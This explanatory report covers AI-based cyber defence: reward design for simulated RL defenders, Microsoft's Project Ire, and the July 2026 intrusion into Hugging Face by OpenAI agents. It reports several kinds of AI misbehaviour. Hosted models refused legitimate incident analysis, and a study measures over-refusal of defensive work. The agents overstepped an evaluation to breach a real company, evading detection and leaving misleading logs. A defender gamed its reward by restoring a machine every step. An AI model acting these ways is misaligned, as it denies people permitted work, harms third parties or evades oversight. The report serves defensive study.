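The worst outcome in MiniCAGE is a disruption of the operational server, and in Yawning Titan it is the loss of every machine. MiniCAGE's complex dense reward is the standard CAGE 2 reward, and its network counts as clean only while the attacker is confined to the user zone.

The two rewards that include a bonus for a clean network did clearly better in Yawning Titan. A simpler dense reward, which only subtracted a point for each compromised machine, did about as badly as the complex one at 6.29, so the penalties for actions can't explain most of the difference. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had also found that a bonus for an uncompromised network trained better defenders.

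Defenders penalised only when the attacker disrupted the operational server did worst, and still allowed about five disruptions per episode. Bates and colleagues explain that disruptions become rarer as a defender improves, which leaves it less to learn from. An operator who penalises an agent only for the worst outcome may therefore train a poor defender, even if avoiding that outcome is the right priority.

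The MiniCAGE results are less favourable to sparse rewards than the paper's conclusion suggests. Their average advantage over the standard reward is small (1.29 compromised machines against 1.41), and the standard reward did better in the worst 5% of cases. The two kinds of defender also protected different servers. Those trained on the standard reward almost never let the attacker disrupt the operational server, but they allowed administrator access to enterprise servers 21.80 times per episode, compared with 1.31 for those trained on the sparse positive reward.

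Bates and colleagues consider the second pattern better aligned with security goals because it keeps the attacker on user machines. They are probably right for a company whose main worry is stolen card data. But a factory that loses a day's production whenever the operational server stops might prefer the standard reward, and no measurement can settle whose priorities are right.

Leaving the penalty for an action out of the reward can also have odd results. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward restored a machine at every one of the 100 steps. They scored a perfect 100 even though the attacker had compromised a machine in about 90 of those steps, because the reward was based only on the state of the network at the end of each step, after the repair. No defender moving second could have done better against that attacker.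 But rebuilding a machine at every step would be intolerable on a working network, and this reward does nothing to discourage it. The same omission did not cause excessive restoring in MiniCAGE, where defenders trained on the sparse positive reward restored machines less often than those trained on the standard one.

### Attackers that were absent from training

A defender overfits when it learns the habits of the attacker it trained against and does badly against others. CAGE 2 gave entrants some reason to allow overfitting, since the organisers scored them against known scripts. *Beyond CAGE* describes the winning design in the first contest as one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a third that chose between them. Designs of this type also did best in CAGE 2. Kiely and colleagues found that a policy trained against one attacker performs poorly against others,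 while one trained against all of them does worse against each than a specialist does.

TTCP's *cage challenge 4* was supposed to encourage more robust defenders. The size of its network varies at random, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each security zone. But the attacker is still a single script that chooses its actions with fixed probabilities.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, changed those probabilities and tested the two defenders whose trained versions are public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Their altered attacker, Wrecker, has the same actions as the original but breaks in faster and spends more of its time doing damage. It also tends to return to machines it already controls, while the original picks its next target at random. Over 100 episodes of 500 steps, both defenders' average losses grew about sixfold, with KEEP's score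 falling from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

Intermediate versions of the attacker show which change did most of the harm to KEEP.

| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Original script | −187 |
| Faster and more damaging, targets still random | −317 |
| The same, with 16% of target choice weighted towards machines it controls | −539 |
| The same, with 32% | −773 |
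| Wrecker, with 64% | −1,116 |

Speed and destructiveness alone raised the loss by about 130 points, and the habit of returning to captured machines added about 800 more. Published threat reports describe kill chains, the steps attackers take from break-in to damage, but this result suggests that a trained defender may depend just as much on which machine attackers target next.

Some of the extra loss comes from facing a more harmful attacker, and even a defender without any overfitting would suffer it. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, and the average gains were only 26, 72 and 109 points. They also added a simple rule that restored compromised machines whenever a defender was free to act. The rule could see the simulator's true state, which no real defender can do for its network, and it improved KEEP's score to −328. So the available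 actions were enough to prevent most of the damage, but KEEP didn't use them in the right places, and a little more training didn't fix that.

### A penalty missing from the documentation

The same audit found that people had been comparing CAGE 4 scores using an incomplete description of the reward. The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a restoration, but the reward tables in the official documentation omit this. The penalty makes some sense because restoring a machine takes it out of service, and the H-MARL Expert paper mentions it. But it accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss against the original attacker and about 40 of the 51 points that separate the two defenders, so most of that gap does not reflect how well they stopped intruders.

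The timing of actions makes the problem worse. In CAGE 4, a restoration takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any new order sent to a defender that is still busy. If the discarded order was a restoration, the team still loses the point. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this by checking whether a defender is busy before issuing an order. When Rice and colleagues turned that check off for H-MARL Expert, it lost 146 more points per episode, roughly doubling its loss, even though it carried out identical actions on the network at every step.

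Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. KEEP chooses its actions at random according to learned probabilities, and the official evaluation doesn't fix those random draws. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard. Making KEEP always take its most probable action doesn't solve the problem, because its score then fell to −552.

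A company that uses a numerical reward therefore has to check the program that calculates it as well as the formula in its policy document. KEEP trained under the penalty for restorations whether or not its users knew about it. If the payment company's reward contained a similar hidden penalty, its agent might delay cleaning a server for a reason no manager had approved.

### Language models as defenders

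A language model can play the same game without training on the reward. It receives its task, the permitted actions and the latest observations as text, and replies with an action and a reason. In an earlier experiment on the first CAGE contest, a defender trained by reinforcement learning gave a language model feedback on its actions. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first to put language models and reward-trained defenders together in CAGE 4, where several defenders share one reward and can exchange only limited information.

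The model's written reasons are an advantage over a reward-trained policy, which produces only an action, and they also revealed a fault in the instructions. The researchers left the option to sleep out of the model's prompt to keep it active, so it had no way to wait when it was busy. They then grouped 499 of its actions from one episode by the reason given. In one group of 101, the reasons mentioned that a decoy was still being set up, but the model ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any order given to a busy defender.

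This complicates the comparison with KEEP, which waits when it is busy. The simulator records each discarded order as sleep, so a language model that keeps issuing useless orders can look as though it is waiting when recorded actions are counted. The researchers suggested that adding a sleep action could improve the model's performance. Until someone repeats the comparison with that change, a difference in score could reflect the missing sleep action as much as defensive skill.

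The language model's fault is much easier to correct. Adding one sentence to the prompt would let it wait, while changing KEEP's priorities requires altering the reward and retraining it. But developers can measure how a trained policy responds to its reward over thousands of episodes that take little compute. They can also adjust a reward weight by a tenth, which they can't do with an instruction such as "stay active".

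### From the simulator to a working network

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in commercial use whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. The differences between a simulator and a real network are a good reason for caution. Real attackers don't take turns, and they adapt and invent methods that aren't in any script. In CAGE 2, analysing a machine always shows whether it is compromised, and most break-ins are visible 95% of the time, but the payment company has no tools that reliable.

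Some of the simulator's errors are simple bugs. The Turing Institute's guide records that the original CAGE 2 software reported every attempt to remove an intruder as successful, even when the intruder was still there. A defender trained on that software received false information about one of its main tools.

The sparse reward that worked best would also be hard to use outside a simulator, because it depends on knowing that the network is clean. Bates and colleagues recommend their count of compromised machines only for training and evaluation, since it requires information that isn't available on a live network. They also say that sparse rewards probably work well here partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. A company that brings in a defensive agent after a break-in wouldn't have that starting point. If it rewarded the agent for having no open alerts instead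 of no compromised machines, it would again be rewarding apparent security.

The penalties are also much too uniform. Restoring any machine in CAGE 2 loses the defender one point, whether the machine is an idle laptop or a busy server, and whether or not an intruder was on it. The payment company could set different penalties for different machines and hours, but someone would have to choose each number and could get it wrong.

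Failures in a simulator are more informative than successes. A high score against a scripted attacker is weak evidence that a defender can stop a real one, but a defender that fails when the attacker merely changes targets is unlikely to cope with a human opponent. A simulator also lets a company test a priority before anyone depends on it. The company could alter one penalty at a time, end episodes at unpredictable moments, use attackers the defender has not faced before, and examine the worst results as well as the average.

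It would have to repeat those tests for every defender it trained. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program, using the same reward and changing only the random starting conditions. The best of the three finished with an average score of −190 and the worst with −317.

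## Automatic malware verdicts: Microsoft's Project Ire and the cost of false alarms

Outside a simulator, nobody can be certain whether an unfamiliar file is malicious. Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype, judges such files without human help. Microsoft's August 2025 announcement, *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, describes the prototype's method and two early tests.

### From an unknown file to a verdict

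Antivirus software can recognise known malware by its signature, but a new program may match no known signature. An expert then has to reverse-engineer it, working out from the machine code what it does. This is slow, and Microsoft Defender scans more than a billion devices a month.

Ire receives the file without any information about who made it or where it came from. Standard tools first identify the type of file and the parts that deserve attention. Other tools map the program's control flow, the orders in which its instructions can run. A language model then works through the program one function (a self-contained block of code) at a time. For each function, it chooses a tool, such as a decompiler, which turns machine code into code a programmer can read. It then summarises what the function does. Ire records each finding in a log called the chain of evidence, so an analyst can trace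 how it reached its conclusion.

Before giving a verdict, Ire can run a validator that compares the claims in its report with the chain of evidence. The validator draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. One test file contained code that shut down antivirus programs by name. Ire correctly judged the file malicious but mistook another function for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported.

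The validator can catch a claim that lacks evidence, but it can't establish that the verdict is right. Microsoft says no program can do that for malware, because many behaviours are ambiguous. For instance, malware authors and makers of commercial software both protect their code against reverse engineering. Expert review is the only standard available, and experts make mistakes too. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that Ire had contradicted a human expert in several cases and been correct. He didn't say in how many cases the expert was right.

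Microsoft calls a detection strong enough to justify automatic blocking a "conviction case". Ire wrote one for a sample from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled group that stays inside its targets' systems for long periods, and Defender now blocks that sample. Microsoft doesn't say in its announcement how probable an attack must be to meet this standard.

### Two tests with very different results

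Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags.

| | Windows drivers | Files other tools had left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | Not given | Nearly 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |

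Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones in the first test came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of all the files correctly. Since the malicious drivers were public, the language model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

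The second test is better evidence because it used files that were created after the language models' training cutoff, that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, and that were waiting for expert review. Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware in this test.

The published rates also suggest that a little over half the files in each test were malicious. If the second test had exactly 4,000 files, about 2,200 were malicious and 1,800 harmless. Ire would have flagged about 580 of the malicious files and 70 of the harmless ones, and called the other 3,350 or so benign, even though nearly half of them were malware.

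Ire was right about nine times in ten when it called one of these files malicious, but about half the time when it called one benign. A security team could therefore reasonably use Ire to find malware sooner, but it would be reckless to cancel the expert's review whenever Ire found nothing wrong.

### What has changed since 2025

Microsoft has published another success but no new error rates. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, from June 2026, describes a single file from a family of backdoors, which are programs that give an intruder continuing access. VirusTotal is a site that scans files with many security products at once. On 28 May, only one of 72 products there flagged the file, and a week later seven of 70 did. Ire judged it malicious in one run, without hints from an analyst.

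This is a good demonstration of what Ire can do when signatures fail, but Microsoft's researchers already had reason to think the file was malware, because they had found it by searching for samples that behaved like a known backdoor. One success on such a file can't show how often Ire blocks harmless programs.

The file also contained misleading text. One function had a name suggesting that it worked with a network driver, although it only set the program to start when the user logged in. Ire noted the suspicious name but didn't claim that the program intercepted traffic. The file also included the string "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which names a known hacking group. Microsoft warns that such a string could bias a language model's verdict, whether or not its author intended that.

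An agent may also adopt the verdict that an analyst's wording implies, so Zeltser, in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, advises analysts to describe samples neutrally. He also tells them to hide earlier reports from the agent and to check that it hasn't mistaken a crashed tool for one that found nothing.

In August 2026 Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still said that the system "will ship" inside Defender under the name Binary Analyzer. The page included the precision and recall from the driver test but not the much lower recall from the harder test.

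### Why a 2% false-positive rate can be far too high

A precision of 0.98 applies only where malware is as common as it was in the driver test. Suppose a company scans one million files, of which 100 are malicious. With a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the system flags 83 of the malicious files and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.4% of its 20,081 flags are correct.

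Nothing about the detector has changed. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of files that are malicious before anyone examines them. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When *b* is one in 10,000, even a small *F* accounts for most of the denominator. For at least half of its flags to be correct, the system could flag no more than about one in 12,000 harmless files.

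Microsoft could fairly reply that Ire doesn't need to run on every file. Tools that need less computing power can screen files first and send Ire only the doubtful ones. Suppose they send it 90 of the 100 malicious files and only 1,000 of the harmless ones. At the driver test's rates, Ire would then flag about 75 malicious files and 20 harmless ones, so 79% of its flags would be right.

But the files that earlier tools can't classify are harder than average, so Ire's rates from the second test are probably a better guide. At those rates, it would flag about 23 malicious files and 40 harmless ones, and only 37% of its flags would be right. Filtering helps a lot, but the company has to measure precision on the files that reach the agent.

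### When to act without approval

Whether 37% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is a real attack, C_fp the cost of a wrongful block, and C_fn the cost of a missed attack. An agent that blocks is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. An agent that does nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Blocking is better when

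(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Here C_fn is the extra loss from missing an attack instead of stopping it. The same rule gives the payment company's threshold of 0.1, with C_fp at 1 point and C_fn at 9 (the 10 points lost to an intruder minus the 1 lost by isolating).

The following costs are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

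| Action | Cost if wrongful | Loss it prevents if the attack is real | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Isolate a hospital's medication server | $600,000 | $900,000 | 40% |
| Cut only that server's outside connections | $6,000 | $720,000 | 0.8% |
| Wipe that server at once | $6 million | $900,000 | 87% |

Isolating the laptop wastes a few hours of one person's work, so the agent should do it even if 98 of every 100 isolations are unnecessary. Isolating the hospital server sends nurses back to paper records and delays treatment. A missed attack on the server does far more harm than one on the laptop, but the threshold for isolating the server is still higher because it depends on the ratio between the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed attack, not on the machine's importance.

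Under these assumptions, a flag from the unfiltered scan, with a 0.4% chance of being correct, doesn't justify any of the four actions. At 37%, the agent should isolate the laptop and cut the hospital server's outside connections, but leave the server running for staff. At 79%, it should isolate the server as well. Even a very low probability of malware can justify cutting the server's outside connections, because doing so prevents 80% of the damage in this example and does little harm when the alarm is false.

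The formula needs a reliable *p*, which Ire's published results don't supply for an individual file. Ire returns a verdict, and its precision in a test is an average over both obvious malware and borderline cases. A language model can state a probability when asked, but the figure is useful only if about 37% of the cases it rates at 37% are attacks.

The harm from errors is also hard to measure. An accountant can estimate what a lost working day costs, but a hospital that puts a delayed dose of medicine into the same formula is making an ethical choice. Its managers should make that choice themselves, because otherwise an agent or its supplier will make it for them through a default setting.

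### Actions that nobody can undo

A technician can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, so the harm from a false alarm stops growing as soon as someone notices it. But wiping the hospital server when the latest backup is incomplete permanently destroys patient records and the evidence of any attack.

The 87% threshold still favors wiping the server too much, because the formula compares wiping it now only with doing nothing. The agent could isolate the server first, let an analyst examine it, and wipe it later if the attack proves real. Isolation stops the intruder almost as well and can be reversed. An agent should therefore take an irreversible step on its own only when no reversible one would stop the damage in time, however confident it is.

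Undoing an action doesn't always undo its harm. Reconnecting a medication server doesn't give a patient the dose they missed while it was offline. Attacks can also do permanent damage, since nobody can make stolen records secret again. This is the best reason for letting an agent isolate machines quickly.

The rule also assumes that mistakes average out, which is reasonable for thousands of separate decisions about laptops but much less so when a supplier sends one verdict to every customer. A mistaken block on a common driver could then disable all their machines in the same hour. A supplier can limit this risk by blocking the file on a small share of machines first and watching for trouble, although the others stay exposed meanwhile.

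### An attacker who wants to be caught

An attacker who knows the agent's rule can change *p*, which so far the agent has only had to estimate. Suppose the hospital server normally produces ten flags a year, eight of them real. *p* is then 80%, and the agent isolates the server at each flag. Someone then uploads 30 harmless documents through the hospital's patient portal, each written to resemble malware.

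If the agent keeps assuming 80%, it isolates the server 30 more times, at a total cost of $18 million in this example. The attacker has shut down the hospital repeatedly without breaking into anything. If the staff notice, they correct the estimate to 20%, because only eight of the 40 flags are real. That is below the 40% threshold, so the agent stops isolating the server for any flag, including the next real intrusion.

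A limit on automatic isolations, such as one a day before a person must approve the next, would prevent the first outcome. But the attacker can use up that allowance with a false alarm and then start the real attack. Relying on evidence that is hard to fake probably helps more. Anyone can put a hacking group's name in a document, but a decoy that really connects to an intruder's server and accepts commands is no longer harmless. Partial responses also help, because an attacker gains little by provoking an action that barely disrupts the hospital.

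### The dispute over how fast to delegate

In August 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argued in *The Defender's Window* that companies should give their security teams AI agents immediately. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Brockman wrote that freely downloadable models were only a few months behind the best ones in hacking ability, and that defenders had to find their own weaknesses before attackers did. He advised giving an agent approved access to code, infrastructure settings and technical documents, starting with the highest-priority systems and without waiting for a company-wide rollout.

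Brockman's evidence was a test on his personal website. In about 15 minutes, an OpenAI model found 13 issues, many of which he thought were not exploitable on their own. It then spent an hour fixing them, including changing live security settings and moving the site to another host. The test shows how quickly an agent can work, but a mistake would have done little more than break his home page, so in the formula the site is closer to the laptop than to the hospital server.

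The detailed advice is more cautious than the slogan. Brockman tells companies to start by giving the agent read-only access and having it review alerts that people have already resolved, while a human makes every decision, rather than begin with an autonomous security operations centre. Later the agent can comment on proposed code changes, then triage live alerts, and then automatically close "narrowly defined false positives". At OpenAI, AI triages almost all initial alerts and can trigger some limited responses, but people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions.

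Closing alerts automatically is riskier than it looks. It doesn't interrupt anyone's work, as isolating a machine can, but a wrong closure means a missed attack. Ire's results on difficult files show that benign verdicts can be unreliable even when malicious ones are usually right. The categories of alerts that an agent may close have to be very narrow, and someone should keep checking a random sample of the closed ones.

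The sharpest reply was SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*, a commentary written on behalf of SimSpace, a company that runs simulated networks for security training. It argues that putting untested agents into production risks disaster, particularly if they have access to live code and settings, because they can create new weaknesses. It recommends testing agents in realistic simulations first.

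The figures behind this reply are weaker than the argument. The commentary contrasts the confidence of almost 80% of security leaders with readiness scores of "just 30%", but the first figure comes from a survey of 93 people and the second from exercises on SimSpace's platform. In SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), 0.30 is the low end for teams in their first exercises, and mature teams score 0.60 to 0.80 or more. The scores also combine people, tools and agents, so they don't measure the agents' performance separately. A more relevant finding is that performance typically drops by 10 to 20% when a team adopts a new tool or agent, then recovers with practice. It would be better for that drop to happen in an exercise than during an attack.

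Both sides have a commercial interest in their advice. OpenAI entered the code security market in March 2026 with Codex Security, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). Brockman recommends that product by name, although he adds that competitors exist. Flavio Villanustre, head of information security at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told SC Media that he broadly agreed with the advice, but that OpenAI had helped create the problem and now seemed to want users to pay it more for protection. SimSpace sells the testing that it says companies need, and its report invites readers to book a demonstration.

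In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These government agencies have no product to sell. The newsletter TinyFish quotes the guidance as telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks.

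This is close to Brockman's sequence. The main disagreement is whether an agent must pass a test before it gets any access to real systems. SimSpace's caution has some force even for read-only access, since an agent that can read every setting and document holds information an attacker would value. But long preparation gives the fleets of attacking agents that OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes more time to exploit weaknesses.

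Brockman's first step can also serve as the test his critics want, if the company measures the results. Suppose the payment company gives an agent copies of 3,000 past files that analysts had carefully examined and found harmless, and the agent flags none. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate on such files is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If one new file in 10,000 is malicious and the agent catches 83% of those, at least 7.7% of its flags should be right. Given the costs used above, that is high enough to let the agent isolate a laptop without asking, but far too low to let it isolate the hospital's medication server.

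## Hugging Face, July 2026: an AI-assisted defence against an AI attacker

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tested a whole defence on a live network, which a test of an agent's verdicts on old files cannot do. AI systems helped the company notice the attack and later reconstruct it, but the early warnings did not lead to an urgent alert in time. The first models that the team asked to analyse the attack refused.

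### Four and a half days in July

Hugging Face's servers automatically process many of the datasets that people publish on its website. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a malicious dataset made one of these servers run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together). On 21 July, OpenAI said that the attack had come from its own AI agents during an internal evaluation of hacking ability.

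Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to a passage that skybrian posted on the discussion site Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

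noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparing the attack from machines outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over internal machines and spreading through the network |
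| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

On the Saturday, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. By 19:53 UTC they had full control of one machine, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters. The credential belonged to a shared account that had those rights only because it was misconfigured.

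A human intruder could have exploited the same mistake, but would probably have taken longer to find it. Willison (2026) quotes the Hugging Face team's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A badly configured account that might have gone unnoticed for months is much more dangerous when an attacker can try thousands of paths in a weekend.

The intrusion reached far but did little damage. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. They gained permission to change some of the company's source code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes. The agents' aims probably limited the damage as much as the defence did, since a thief with the same administrator rights could have taken far more.

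### Why the alerts stayed small

Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to triage its security records. According to the disclosure, this system discovered the attack by recognising that several separate events were related.

The later timeline is more critical of the company's defences. According to noze's summary, several layers of those defences produced signals during the attack, including the central system that collects and compares security logs. But the signals were not raised in severity as they should have been, or combined into a single picture while the attack was running.

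Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. The disclosure, written on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. The agents had already gained administrator rights the previous Saturday night.

In an article for the security training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee writes that one reason for the delay was that the agents' early probes appeared as low-confidence alerts, each below the threshold for escalation. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that the Hugging Face team reviewed. A system that judges alerts separately can therefore dismiss each one correctly under its own rule and still miss the intrusion.

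Some invented numbers show how much information such a system loses. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the accounts a company monitors is under an intruder's control. Suppose also that a certain warning sign, such as a sign-in at an odd hour, is ten times as likely on a compromised account as on a clean one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an intrusion after the signs = odds before × 10 × 10 × …

with one factor of 10 for each independent sign.

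| Independent warning signs | Probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 91% |

Five such signs together indicate a probable break-in, even though each one, triaged separately, would be rated 99.9% likely to be harmless. In the earlier example of the hospital's medication server, where isolation was justified above a probability of 40%, four signs would be enough.

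The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. A faulty software update can cause all five signs on an account that has not been compromised, and a system that treated them as separate evidence would raise a false alarm with high confidence.

The defender also has to recognise that the signs come from the same intruder, and the agents made this difficult. They worked from many short-lived machines, created their own valid identity tokens, and sent messages through more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public web service. Much of their other traffic went through well-known file-sharing sites, which don't trigger alarms based on a site's reputation. A triage system that groups alerts by machine, account or address would have separated related events.

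A language model may be better at this than a fixed rule, because it can compare records in different formats and find connections that nobody anticipated. But it can connect only the records it receives. If the payment company's agent reviews each alert in a fresh session, without the previous day's alerts, even a more capable model won't be able to connect them.

Hugging Face says it has since improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should help with weekend attacks, provided the signal is first rated as high-severity. Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers that employees have no reason to use. If someone is 10,000 times as likely to touch a decoy during an intrusion as at other times, a single use raises the probability of an intrusion in the example from one in 10,000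 to 50%. Lee says AI attackers can't easily tell decoys from real systems, so they may be particularly likely to set off these alarms.

### Reading 17,000 events in hours

While stopping the intrusion, the security team recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The logs showed what the attacker had tried to do, in detail that victims rarely get, but they were too long to read by hand. At one minute per action, an analyst would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to review 17,600 actions.

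Hugging Face gave the logs to analysis agents built on a language model. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, extracted traces that the team could search for elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the attacking agents had split up, encrypted and compressed their data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many secrets as the team found after reproducing the encryption key. The missed secrets mattered because a company can't revoke a stolen password until it knows about the theft.

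The attacking agents also left misleading evidence. Lee describes records full of the agents' monologues and scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). An analysis agent that accepted an attacker's false claim of success would report damage that never happened. The team reduced this risk by comparing the attacker's logs with records from its own platform.

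Where the team could not be sure, it replaced machines instead of trying to explain everything on them. According to Lee, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. He advises other victims to rebuild rather than reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary. This is reasonable for servers with reliable clean copies, as long as someone saves the evidence first.

### Refused in the middle of an incident

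Hugging Face first tried to run the analysis agents on leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code from the logs. noze reports that the guardrails on two of these models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, treated analysing an exploit as equivalent to launching one.

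A provider can block a dangerous request by training the model to decline it or by running a separate filter that reads the conversation and stops the conversation if needed. Both methods can produce false positives, blocking harmless requests much as a malware detector can flag harmless files. Because of a false positive, the tool Hugging Face had planned to use stopped working during an emergency.

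The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without a provider's filter. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure and used it to decode the attackers' data and analyse the logs, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it went to another company.

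Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves, and noted that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. Lee agrees, and warns that a procedure for requesting an exception from a provider does not replace a model the team has already tested.

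This is harder for a small company. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether organisations without expensive hardware were defenceless. Another replied that GLM 5.2 would run on four small desktop machines at a reasonable price, but gave no test results.

The refusals had a different cause from the failures in the earlier cases. Hugging Face had stated its goal clearly, and the hosted models may well have been able to do the work. But an agent built on a hosted model acts under the provider's priorities as well as the operator's, and the operator writes only its own. If the payment company tells its agent to examine an intruder's script and the provider's filter misclassifies the request as writing an attack, the company can't fix this by rewording its own policy.

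### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models refuse legitimate defensive work. It used 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved everything the students were doing, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

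The study used three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. That count includes advice to consult a professional and generic answers without usable details, as well as outright refusals. A program identified these responses by looking for typical phrases.

| Type of request | Share refused |
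|---|---|
| System hardening (making a machine more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The last row seems at odds with Hugging Face's experience, since providers blocked its log analysis. The likely explanation is that the students' requests about logs contained little attack language, while Hugging Face submitted thousands of real commands and pieces of malicious code. The researchers also assigned categories by keyword, so a request to explain an exploit found in a log could have been counted in another row.

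Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but they appear to have sorted the students' own requests by keyword rather than compared each one with a neutrally worded version. Students who mention exploits may also be asking for more dangerous things.

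Keywords can't explain most of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed word, and that around 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none. Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. They scored each classifier on how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) scored 0.827.

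The models therefore seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, regardless of wording. This error is more sophisticated than keyword matching and harder for defenders to avoid. An analyst can replace the word "payload", but asking how an intruder's program survives a restart still raises a subject that also interests people who write such programs.

### When stating authorisation makes things worse

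Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in an approved competition, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. They refused 50% of requests that included both such a statement and an attack word, but there were probably only about ten of these, judging from the published percentages.

Part of this finding is only a correlation. People are more likely to explain themselves when they know a request sounds suspicious, so the authorised requests may have been riskier to begin with. To test this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the statement, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

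That is better evidence that the statement itself did harm, but the effect was small in absolute terms, at about ten requests that the models answered after first refusing them. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the models might have answered some of these requests if the researchers had resubmitted them unchanged.

If the effect is real and persists in newer models, it is a particular problem for security agents. Developers normally begin an agent's instructions by describing its role and authority, which is the kind of statement that seemed to backfire. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished the job.

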